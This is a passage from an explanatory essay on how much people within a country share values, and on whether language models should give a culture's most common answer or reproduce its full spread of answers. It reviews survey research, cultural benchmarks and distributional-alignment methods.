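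When the same samples were grouped by occupation, seven broad categories accounted for about 50% of the variance in power distance, far more than country did. Occupation also explained more of the variance in individualism. Country explained more of the variance in masculinity, 18.5% compared with 12.8% for occupation, but having many more categories gave it an advantage. Age and gender explained very little.

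Taras and colleagues also looked for the number of groups that best fit the data and never found more than eight. For individualism, four groups fit best, ranging from poorer and more collectivist to richer and more individualist. The researchers suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work-related values may be more like those of a Shanghai lawyer than those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

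This is good evidence that national borders are poor boundaries for work values, but weaker evidence that nations don't matter. Several of the characteristics that outperformed country, such as economic freedom and corruption, are measured country by country. Grouping by these characteristics combines countries and periods into a few types, so the finding partly reflects similarities between countries. The average participant was 29 years old with 14 years of education, so older or less educated people might show a different pattern.

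### Distances between countries and inside them

In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) applied the *fixation index*, which geneticists use for variants of a gene, to survey answers. The index is the share of the variance that lies between populations, as in the table above. It reaches 1 when everyone in one population says yes and everyone in the other says no. Because it uses the frequency of each answer, it can distinguish two countries with the same average but different spreads.

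The data came from 170,247 people in 80 countries who took part in the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2014. The researchers merged answers on the same side of a scale, such as "very important" and "rather important", so that they wouldn't mistake a habit of giving extreme answers for a difference in values. The distances therefore leave out differences in how strongly people hold a view.

The distance from the United States was 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt. Egypt was the most distant country in the data, yet more than three-quarters of the variance lay within the two countries. For a single yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.234 would correspond to about 74% saying yes in one country and 26% in the other. Egyptians and Americans can therefore differ greatly as populations even though many people in each country hold the view that is more common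 in the other.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions inside large populations. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Regions of India were about as far apart as the United States and Japan, although the estimates are rough because some regions had only about 100 respondents. India's national average is therefore a less accurate guide to a given region than the US average is. In smaller samples, Yao and colleagues also found that leaving out subgroups shifted estimates of a community's values.

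The low American figure does not mean that Americans agree. If every region had a similar mix of liberals and conservatives, the regions would look alike no matter how strongly their residents disagreed. America's regions look more like the districts in example question Q2, and India's look more like those in Q3.

### Can there be a national culture without agreement?

Ethnographers who live in two societies often report that the societies' values differ greatly, while surveys find relatively small differences. D'Andrade (2008) tried to explain this contrast in *A Study of Personal and Cultural Values*, which compares Americans, Japanese and Vietnamese. He argued that people live with two sets of values, one personal and the other institutionalised. Questionnaires that ask people what matters to them measure personal values, while ethnographers observe people in schools, offices and families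 that are organised around institutionalised values.

Suppose employees in two countries care equally about time with their children, but firms in one country promote those who stay until the manager leaves, while firms in the other promote those who finish early. A visitor would see very different attitudes to work, but a survey of personal values might find no difference. If D'Andrade is right, ethnographers and surveys can both be correct, because ethnographers describe institutionalised values and surveys measure personal ones. This explanation requires an independent way to identify institutionalised values, because otherwise it could account for any mismatch between fieldwork and surveys.

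Shalom Schwartz, who co-wrote the 2011 study, similarly argued in 2014 that low agreement does not refute the existence of national cultures, because a culture is a pressure external to individuals. People encounter this pressure in laws, lessons and employers' expectations, and respond to it differently because they have different temperaments and histories. On this view, the average of their values can still indicate which values the culture encourages.

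National averages can rank countries reliably even though a person's country poorly predicts that person's values. Suppose the total variance is 100, with 5 between countries and 95 within them. If we average the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen people in each country, the variance due to individual differences shrinks to 95 divided by 1,000, or about 0.1, which is tiny compared with 5.

A reliable average could still measure something other than cultural pressure, however, and Schwartz's reply needs three further things to be true:

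- **The pressure is largely the same throughout the country.** The results for occupations and for Indian regions cast doubt on this. If managers and labourers face opposite expectations about obedience, the national average may describe neither.
- **The pressure moves people's own values in its direction.** On Q4, the pressure is presumably towards no, but the average of personal answers points to yes.
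- **Other causes do not produce the differences between averages.** An older population might value security more, for example, without any difference in what its schools and laws encourage.

Researchers could test the reply by measuring the pressure separately. Taras and colleagues describe one attempt, in which Engeser and colleagues compared schoolbooks from two German states, Baden-Württemberg and Bremen, to see whether stories that praise achievement are more common where the climate is more achievement-minded. They found what they expected, but two states in one country are a narrow basis for a theory of national culture.

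Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, argue that averages fail to capture which values fit together or conflict among the members of a culture. Using two rounds of the European Social Survey, they instead describe a culture by how many of its members hold each set of priorities. This lets them distinguish a country where half the people put tradition first and half put independence first from one where everybody rates the two equally.

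In his reply, Schwartz may save the idea of a national culture, but he does so by giving up the claim that a culture consists of values its members share. On his account, a national average describes what people are under pressure to value, so it is a poor description of what any particular person values.

### Tight and loose cultures

Societies also differ in how much their members agree. In 2011 Michele Gelfand and colleagues distinguished *tight* societies, with many strong norms and little tolerance for deviant behaviour, from *loose* ones, with weak norms and more tolerance. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, Gelfand's survey asked people whether their country has many norms that people are supposed to follow, and whether others strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour. It therefore measured perceived enforcement rather than agreement itself.

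Uz (2015) proposed measuring a society's looseness by the spread of its people's answers to the World Values Survey, reasoning that looser societies should produce more varied values. But Uz's measures correlated with Gelfand's at only 0.16 to 0.30, which means they share at most 9% of their variation. A society can apparently enforce rules about behaviour strictly while its members privately hold values quite different from one another's.

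Countries with similar average values can differ in how much their people agree. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism scale, but Muthukrishna and colleagues report that beliefs and values vary more in Brazil, and that the two countries are at opposite ends of the tight–loose spectrum. Any single answer will therefore tend to misdescribe more people in Brazil than in Turkey. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) found that disagreement seemed to be rising within some countries and falling within others, so there is no general trend towards or away from agreement.

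### Which kinds of question people agree on

The case for a shared national culture is strongest for knowledge and etiquette. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusions to values, and allow that country may be the best guide to language and customs. Everyday norms differ between societies, according to a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses this survey as a benchmark. However, differences between societies' average ratings do not show that people within each society agree. The practical need to coordinate is a better reason than the surveys to think that people in a country share knowledge and etiquette.

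People in one country agree a lot about abstract values, but little of that agreement is specific to their country. An accurate list of what most of them consider important would look much the same for neighbouring countries. The remaining differences are more likely to concern conformity, or how people act on a value.

**Moral and political disputes** fit the distributed view best. Taras and colleagues quote the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who flew thousands of miles to look for moral variation and later found more of it in a poor neighbourhood a few blocks from his university. National differences on these questions can still be large. On Durmus and colleagues' question about democracy and the economy, about 19% of the variance lies between the United States and Russia if the two countries are weighted equally, a high share for this research. Even so, about two in five Americans and one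 in six Russians did not give the answer chosen by their own country's majority.

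## Should a model give a culture's most common answer?

Many requests allow only one answer. A multiple-choice question accepts one option, and a guest at the door wants to know whether to take off her shoes. The culture's most common answer is the obvious choice in such cases.

### The argument from equal costs

Suppose a model must give one answer, and we count an error whenever a randomly chosen member of the population would have answered differently. If we weight all errors equally, an answer's expected error is the share of people who don't give it, and the most common answer minimizes that share. On Q1 of the four example questions, "yes" is wrong for 8% of adults and "no" for 92%. On Q2, "yes" is wrong for 45% and "no" for 55%.

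Varying the answer in proportion to a culture's responses produces more errors than always giving the most common one. A model that said yes to Q2 in 55% of conversations and no in the rest would be wrong 49.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55), compared with 45% if it always said yes. On Q1, answering in proportion would nearly double the errors, from 8% to 14.7%. Proportional answering is better only if error is measured by how closely the model matches the whole distribution of answers.

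The weak point is the assumption that all wrong answers are equally harmful. For example, if the question is whether guests may take photographs at a ceremony, a guest wrongly told "yes" may offend the family, while one wrongly told "no" only misses a picture. If offending the family is twice as bad, then on Q2, where 55% say yes and 45% say no, the expected harm is 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 for "yes" and 0.55 for "no". The model should therefore say no, although most people say yes.

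On Q2, "no" becomes the better answer once a wrong "yes" is more than 1.22 times as bad as a wrong "no". On Q1, the threshold is 11.5 times. We rarely know precisely how much worse one error is than the other, so the most common answer is a safer choice when nearly everyone agrees than when the majority is narrow.

### Why the remaining answers look like noise

The shared view gives a stronger reason to choose the most common answer. If the variation is mostly error, as Romney argued, that answer is usually a good estimate of the correct one, and a researcher can discard the others as noise. If each person independently has an 80% chance of giving the shared answer, at least three of five people will give it 94% of the time.

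On the distributed view, the same five people are a very small sample of a population that may disagree. A majority of five randomly chosen adults would say yes to Q1 99.5% of the time, but to Q2 only 59% of the time. Someone who asked five people Q2 would therefore get the population's most common answer wrong about two times in five. The votes alone do not show which view is right, because a 3–2 vote could come from people who are unsure of a custom or from people who disagree about it.

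### How benchmarks build in one correct answer

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In their review of 20 cultural benchmarks, AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguish four ways of framing culture:

- **Knowledge:** facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall, such as the food people eat on a holiday.
- **Preference:** moral, social or political attitudes that members share, usually taken from surveys or pooled ratings.
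- **Dynamics:** what people do with language and stories in particular situations, where meaning depends on the speaker, the audience and the occasion.
- **Bias:** stereotypes about groups that a model may repeat.

AlKhamissi and colleagues find that most prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference. Both are easy to score if each question has a correct answer. Six of the benchmarks, they report, use the majority vote as the correct answer and treat disagreement as noise. One of the six, Social Chemistry 101, collected explanations that show people reasoning differently about everyday norms, but it still trains models on the most common judgments.

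AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand and do not claim they are representative. Their count of six benchmarks that assume consensus also seems low, because it omits BLEnD and CulturalBench, which both select answers by majority.

For BLEnD, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 countries and regions about everyday matters such as snacks, school sports and family life. Five people answered each question and could give up to three short answers. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong options come from other countries. The researchers dropped questions on which every answer had only one vote. On average, the top answer received 3.16 votes out of five, so nearly two of the five people did not give it. The short-answer version accepts any answer that at least one of the five gave.

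A single label is reasonable for many of these questions. "What is the most common snack for school children?" is a question about the mode, so the answer can be correct even if some children prefer something else. The same procedure becomes a problem when researchers use it for questions about what people find acceptable or right.

The label also depends on where the five people live, and Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the five sometimes came from the same locality. If a researcher asked five northerners Q3, the majority would say yes 99% of the time, whereas a majority of five southerners would say no 94% of the time. In either case, the majority's answer would become the label for the whole country.

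*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used an extended version of BLEnD covering 33 language-culture pairs. Reviewers flagged multiple-choice questions for removal if they had more than one correct answer. Pinetree, one of the best teams, told its models to favour "nationally salient norms when regional variation exists". That is sensible for winning the competition, but on Q3 it would lead a model to answer yes to southerners, 80% of whom say no.

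A stricter vote avoids some of these problems. For CulturalBench, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if at least four of five people from the region agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 regions. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes most contested questions, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles them. A yes-or-no question with the same split as Q2 would still pass by chance about 39% of the time, and in a third of those cases the label would be "no".

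Chiu and colleagues allowed a question to have several correct answers, as when people in China use both chopsticks and spoons. On a demanding true-or-false version of the test, the models of the time averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on the 142 questions with several. The gap for humans was only 6.1 percentage points. Those models are now old, but the result shows why a benchmark should include such questions, since a model that picks one typical answer can score well on a benchmark without them.

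Some labels come from written norms rather than votes. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built *NormAd* from the etiquette norms of 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. They had GPT-4 write a short scene to fit each norm and a label chosen in advance. In one scene, a dinner guest empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The norm in Egypt is to leave a little food, so the correct label is that his behaviour is unacceptable. AlKhamissi and colleagues mistakenly include NormAd among the benchmarks based on majority votes, but it has a similar weakness. Reviewers from the United States, Mexico and India checked whether a sample of scenes and labels fitted the norms, and could not tell the researchers how many Egyptians would mind an empty plate.

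Keeping the individual votes would be an easy improvement. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell culturally specific norms from universal ones, includes all three annotators' votes on each of its 3,323 norms. Only 85 have a split vote, partly because the benchmark includes only norms whose label at least two annotators accepted.

### When opinion moves and the mode does not

A single label can also hide change over time. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question in the same country in an older and a newer survey. It used 408 questions with ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", from two repeated international surveys, the World Values Survey (1995 to 2022) and the International Social Survey Programme (1985 to 2022). Each question needed at least 500 respondents in each country and survey round.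 The resulting dataset, weighted to match each population, has 10,360 pairs of response distributions from 72 countries.

They measured change with the normalised Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for no change to 1 if everyone moved from one end to the other. They called a pair stable if the distance was at most 0.03. By that threshold, 2,607 pairs were stable, and the distribution had shifted in the other 7,753.

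In 68.2% of the shifted pairs, the modal answer stayed the same. In 8.5% of the stable pairs, it changed.

One of the stable pairs comes from the United States, where the survey asked how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs:

| Answer | 1987 | 1992 | Running total, 1987 | Running total, 1992 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong conflict | 9.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 12.6% | 2.8 |
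| Strong conflict | 39.2% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 4.0 |
| Not very strong conflict | 43.3% | 38.8% | 92.3% | 91.8% | 0.5 |
| No conflict | 7.7% | 8.2% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps between the running totals add up to 7.3 percentage points. Dividing that by three, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, gives 2.4 points, or a distance of 0.024. Opinion barely moved between the 1987 and 1992 surveys, but the most common answer changed from "not very strong" to "strong". A benchmark would mark "strong conflict" wrong if it were based on the 1987 survey but right if it were based on the 1992 survey.

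The opposite happened in Bangladesh when people were asked whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country. The most common answer was "very bad" in both 1996 and 2018, but its share fell from 70.1% to 38.9%. Over the same period, the share who called army rule fairly or very good rose from 6.8% to 39.0%, so the two groups were about equal by 2018. The distance between the two years' answers is about 0.25, which falls in the study's category of very strong shifts.

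Bangladesh also shows that the most common answer may not be the best single answer on an ordered scale, even for one year. If being two steps off is twice as bad as being one step off, "fairly bad" is a better answer for 2018 than the most common one, "very bad". "Fairly bad" is 0.91 steps from people's answers on average, while "very bad" is 1.13.

The 68.2% figure is less of a problem for giving the most common answer than it seems, because most of the shifted pairs (5,535 of 7,753) had distances below 0.10. If support for a custom falls from 92% to 85%, a visitor still needs the same advice. The figure is a bigger problem for benchmarks, because a model could be decades out of date and still choose the right option.

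Language models can miss changes in a culture's answers over time. Saha and colleagues asked six models to estimate the survey percentages for each year, and analysed the three-quarters of question–country pairs on which each model performed best. GPT-5.4 came within 0.10 of both surveys for 80.3% of stable pairs, but for only 19.5% of pairs with very strong shifts. In about 80% to 87% of shifted pairs, depending on the model, the estimates for both years were closer to the same survey. When the prompt did not mention a year, the estimates were closest to the newest survey less than half the time.

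### Where one answer is enough

Giving the most common answer works best for etiquette on which people largely agree. Suppose Q1 is whether guests should take off their shoes, and 92 of 100 hosts want them to. A visitor who is told "yes" will do what those 92 hosts want, and knowing the exact percentage would hardly change what she does.

People may also dislike answers that treat a settled matter as open. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native Arabic speakers from five countries rate six models' replies to 1,623 sensitive prompts and explain their ratings. The raters cited a secular or Western framing, which included presenting settled matters as "both-sides" questions, in 28% of their explanations for low scores for Gemini 3.1 and 33% for GPT-5. They cited excessive neutrality in a further 18% and 14%, respectively.

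But the researchers chose topics on which Arab and Western expectations differ sharply, and set aside variation among Arabs. Their study is therefore better evidence that people object to false balance than that most questions are settled. On the most contested prompts, some raters gave the lowest score and others the highest, and both groups had coherent reasons.

Giving the most common answer serves the visitor well on Q1, but on Q2 and Q3 it hides the answers of 45% of the people. Testing a model on majority answers would not reveal this. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that models can match majority choices and still fail to match the distribution of responses.

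Giving the most common answer in the user's district partly solves the problem for Q3. If the model says yes to northerners and no to southerners, it misdescribes 150 people (50 in the north and 100 in the south) instead of 450. This doesn't help on Q2, where both districts are split 55 to 45 and "yes" misdescribes 225 people in each.

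## Should a model reproduce the full spread of answers?

Any single answer to Q2 misdescribes at least 450 of the 1,000 adults in the example. A model could instead say yes and no as often as people do, which is the aim of distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani write this aim as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is a question, y is one of its answers and g is a named group. The left side is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the right side is the share of the group that gives it. On Q2, for the whole country, the model's probability of yes should be 0.55.

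On Q1 the model should say yes 92% of the time, so a model that split its answers evenly would be more varied but far from the target. The target also depends on the group. On Q3 it is 0.55 for the country, 0.90 for the north and 0.20 for the south.

### Log loss

Suppose a model must state a probability for each answer before we pick a person at random. Its penalty, called *log loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that person's answer.

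If a share p of people say yes and the model gives yes a probability of q, its expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression is zero only where q = p, and the loss rises on either side. The model therefore does best by stating the true share. On Q2, where p is 0.55, the numbers are:

| Model's probability of yes | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 55% | 0.69 (the minimum) |
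| 65% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 1.09 |
| 99% | 2.08 |

Log loss penalizes small errors lightly and overconfidence heavily. When the model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, almost all of the loss comes from the 45% of people who say no, each of whom adds a loss of 4.61.

If a model is scored by counting its wrong answers, as in the earlier argument that treats all errors as equally bad, it does best by always saying yes to Q2. Under log loss, it does best by giving yes a probability of 55%. The first rule scores the answer a model chooses and the second scores the probability it states, so a model can do best under both by estimating 55% and saying yes when it has to choose.

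Language models first learn from text by minimising log loss on the next token, which encourages them to spread their probability over the things people might write. But the probabilities they learn reflect the writers in the training data, who are not a random sample of any country. Developers then train the models further on human ratings of their replies. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to spread their probability less evenly over multiple-choice answers.

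### Two distances

Researchers can compare a model with a population by measuring how far apart their answer distributions are. For answers without an order, such as a choice between five religions, a simple measure is *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each answer. A model that answers yes to Q2 with 99% probability is off by 0.44 on yes and 0.44 on no, so the distance is 0.44.

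This measure works less well on a scale. In the following invented example, two models both overlook the 40% of people who strongly agree, but model B moves them to the opposite end:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 0% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The total variation distance is 0.40 for both models. The normalised Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far along the scale the answers have moved, is 0.13 for model A and 0.40 for model B. Many studies instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and, like total variation, does not depend on the order of the answers.

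Distances for different countries are hard to compare, because some distributions are easier to match than others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to play 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States and rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. In the World Values Survey, 52% of Chinese respondents answer 1, whereas American answers are spread out, with peaks at both ends. The Polish model Bielik's answers were closer to the Chinese ones (a distance of 0.173) than to the Slovak (0.249) or American ones (0.288). The researchers attribute this to the narrow Chinese distribution, which a model that concentrates its answers can match more easily, rather than to a better understanding of China.

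### GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the work on matching national distributions started with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset Durmus and colleagues built in 2023. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, along with the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. The researchers scored a model's similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's. When the prompt didn't mention a country, their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

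Country prompting changed the answers but could overshoot. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of Russians chose it. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%. The model gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which was the most common answer among Russians, at 42.1%. It explained its choice by referring to traditional family values and the Orthodox church.

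Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that their method misses much of the variation within countries, and that it was unclear what to do when people in a country disagree. Their data record the disagreement, since the shares include the minority answers, but the researchers left open whether a model should reproduce it.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Durmus and colleagues took the distribution from the model's token probabilities. Researchers can also collect many answers and count them, or ask the model to state the percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the three methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. To collect many answers, they told the model to write 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 members of the group had responded. Asking the same question in 30 separate conversations instead would only estimate the token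 probabilities.

They tested five models on American political opinions, questions from GlobalOpinionQA and people's interest in 235 books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers:

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
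| Anthropic Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Treating all options as equally likely gave a distance of 0.363, so the token probabilities were less accurate than a guess made with no information about the group. These probabilities seem to understate what the models had learned. In a simpler test, the researchers gave a model the percentage of flips on which a biased coin lands heads and prompted it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were still very inaccurate, but the model could give the right percentages and write a fairly accurate string of heads and tails.

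Meister and colleagues use the term *knowledge-to-simulation gap* for the difference between how well a model can describe a spread of answers and how well it can produce one. They measure the gap by comparing the last two columns, which probably overstates it somewhat, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average by chance. The token probabilities don't have this sampling error, but part of their error came from overconfidence. Choosing a better temperature cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273.

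Stating the percentages well is also a low bar. On the American opinion and book questions, crowd workers' guesses were off by 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a social survey on people's guesses about each other.

These models are old, but newer ones show the same gap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe a population's answers more accurately than they simulate them, although models that do one well tend to do the other well too. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the stated percentages and the token probabilities gave different most likely answers on a large fraction of questions. A model may therefore report that most people say yes, but usually answer no when it plays one of them. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compared models' knowledge of the direction of effects with the effects that appear when they simulate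 people. Every model had a gap, including the best one, GLM-5.3, which scored 0.847 on knowledge and 0.453 on simulation.

### What works now

The most direct remedy is to train a model on survey shares with log loss. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, using 70% of 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Adjusting the temperature by the same amount for all questions, without training, lowered the original model's distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing people's answers to every question.

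Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially related ones. For example, training on politics or COVID-19 brought the model closer to people's answers about trust in institutions. But the respondents were all Americans, so the result does not show that a model trained on some countries would do well on a new one.

The training also made the model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over the letters A to D even when only one is correct. Jo trained a second copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. This copy improved on the knowledge test but left about one in three short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines.

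Another approach builds the national distribution from smaller groups and needs no survey answers for training. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model pick the characteristics that matter for a question, such as age, gender and religion, and list the combinations found in a country. For each combination, the model writes several different perspectives and predicts the answers from each. The method then averages the predictions within and across groups.

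They tested it on 28,763 question–country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, covering 131 countries. In 56.8% of these pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. With four fairly small open models, the method's Jensen–Shannon distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities. With Qwen3-14B, for example, the distance was 0.408 for simply naming the country, 0.337 for Modular Pluralism and 0.276 for the new method.

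Much of the gain came from letting members of a group disagree. When Wu and colleagues allowed only one perspective per group, the distance for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.211 to 0.314 for countries and from 0.267 to 0.381 for groups. They could check about 79% of the groups against individual survey records. The result fits the distributed view, because even people of the same age, gender and religion can give different answers.

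But the method worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when groups counted in proportion to their size. If the predictions for each group were right and the sizes were known, proportional weights would reproduce the national figures exactly. The sizes are only approximate, because the method treats characteristics such as age and religion as independent. Wu and colleagues also found larger errors for larger groups. The national totals are therefore more accurate than the group predictions behind them, and equal weighting may work better only because it hides some of the errors.

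*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers into training material. Language models wrote everyday dilemmas based on the answers of 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Each dilemma came with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't, making about 500,000 sets of a dilemma and two replies. The respondents differ from each other about as much in this material as they did in the original survey.

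The researchers then trained a separate model for each of five countries to prefer the fitting replies. They compared its behaviour with national averages on nine dimensions from GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. The trained model's average error was 15.7% lower than the original model's for Japan and 27.7% lower for India. When asked which reply was more typical of their country, people in India, Brazil and Japan picked the trained model's over the original's 66% of the time.

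These results are little help in judging the spread of answers within a country, because both tests use questions about a typical or average view. A model that always gave a moderate reply could score as well as one whose replies were as divided as the country. The five models also kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, or 30% when they were trained to imitate the preferred replies. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current training loses some of the differences present in the data.

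Asking for a forecast takes much less compute than training. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, three of the four models did better when asked to forecast how someone from a country would answer than when asked to answer as if they came from there. Forecasting worked better in all 13 combinations of language and country with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only seven with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

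This study scored one answer per question against the whole distribution of human answers, so even a perfect forecaster would not get a distance of zero. On Q2, the best single answer, "yes", is 0.45 away from the population's answers. The result is good evidence that forecasting helps a model give a more representative answer, but it does not show that the model can predict how large the minority is.

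### Knowing a distribution and acting it out

Suppose a model has perfectly learned the distribution of answers to Q1, whether guests should take off their shoes. If 1,000 visitors each ask once and the model samples its answers from that distribution, it will tell about 80 of them to keep their shoes on. A sampled answer agrees with a randomly chosen member of the culture less often than the most common answer does, as the error counts for Q1 and Q2 showed earlier.

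Each of the 80 visitors has received bad advice, and it doesn't help them that the model's answers have the right proportions overall. The model would have served them better by using the distribution to pick an answer, or by telling them that 92% of hosts want shoes off.

One argument for sampling is that a model talks to very many people. Durmus and colleagues worry that models could make people's beliefs more uniform. If millions of people asked about Q2 and all heard "yes", a narrow majority might grow because of the model. Sampling would avoid this, but it would give hundreds of thousands of people the minority's answer as though it were the culture's. Telling everyone that opinion is split 55 to 45 protects the minority view without misleading anyone.

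Sampling makes more sense when each output stands for one person in a simulated crowd. A survey designer who wants 1,000 practice questionnaires needs about 450 with the answer no to Q2, and a model that always answers yes would produce none. Even then, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for the percentages and having another program make the random draw, which avoids the knowledge-to-simulation gap for a single question.

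On the distributed view, the sampling objection is about how to use a description of a culture, and misusing a correct description doesn't make it wrong. The objection is more serious if the description omits who holds which views or which views go together, since Theodore Schwartz counted both as part of the culture.

### A correct total can hide reversed groups

A model that reverses the districts in Q3 still gets the national total right. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example of such a reversal, the total variation distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

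Czolgowski and Iyasele found a real case in which an average hid opposite changes. They took the five groups that Bielik had portrayed worst, all of them American, and trained the model on each group's most common answers rather than its full distribution. They left out every question about religion. Even so, the model's answers about the importance of God moved closer to those of all five groups, by an average of 16.8%.

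Across the other 58 groups, the average change was small and not statistically significant. However, the distance rose by an average of 50.2% for the Chinese groups and fell by an average of 10.4% for the Slovak ones. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, it more than tripled. The training had pushed the model towards more religious answers for every group, which made it better at portraying Slovaks but worse at portraying the largely secular Chinese.

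Reporting results by group would catch such errors, but researchers can divide a sample only so finely. Czolgowski and Iyasele had to drop nine of their 72 planned groups because the survey had fewer than ten respondents in each. For groups only slightly larger, the uncertainty interval around the distance was about 0.30 wide, which is more than most of the differences they wanted to measure.

### Which answers go together

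A model could get every question right in every district and still misrepresent how people's answers to different questions are related. On both Q2 and Q4, 55% of adults in each district privately say yes. The share who say yes to both could be anything from 10% to 55%. If it is 55%, the country has two camps that disagree about both questions. If it is about 30%, the answers are unrelated, and knowing a woman's answer to one question doesn't help her neighbours predict her answer to the other. If it is 10%, everyone who says no to one question says yes to the other. A test that scores one question at a time cannot distinguish between these three very different societies.

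*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore argues that a representative model must also preserve the correlations between questions. It averages each demographic group's answers to each question, then checks whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, both in the survey and in the model's answers. This check would detect a model that misses how answers to Q3 follow the division between north and south. But it would not detect the two camps on Q2 and Q4 if both were equally common in every group, because all the groups would have the same averages.

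Current models are poor at reproducing the correlations between people's answers to different questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither assigning the model a persona nor training it reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. It also cites a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers. Simulated people seem to be too consistent, as if all their opinions followed from a single trait, such as being conservative. A real population includes devout people who support divorce and atheists who oppose it.

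One possible fix is to have the model fill in a whole questionnaire for one imagined person, showing it the earlier answers each time. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that this captured the relationships between answers better than training on separate questions, but usually made the share of people giving each answer less accurate. It proposes using one model to estimate those shares and another to write complete questionnaires, then selecting questionnaires so that their combined answers match the estimated shares. Question order may also matter. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examines how a model can produce different populations depending on which question it answers first.

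On the shared view, these failures matter little, because the correlations among minority answers are mostly patterns in people's mistakes. On the distributed view, they are failures to represent the culture, and a low average distance does not make up for them. But researchers cannot test a model against the complete distribution that the distributed view requires, because even eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible combinations of answers, more than the 1,200 people in a typical national sample of the World Values Survey. They have to choose which groups and which pairs of questions to check, and to do that they need some idea of which differences matter in the culture.

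## Can a shared answer key be recovered from people who disagree?

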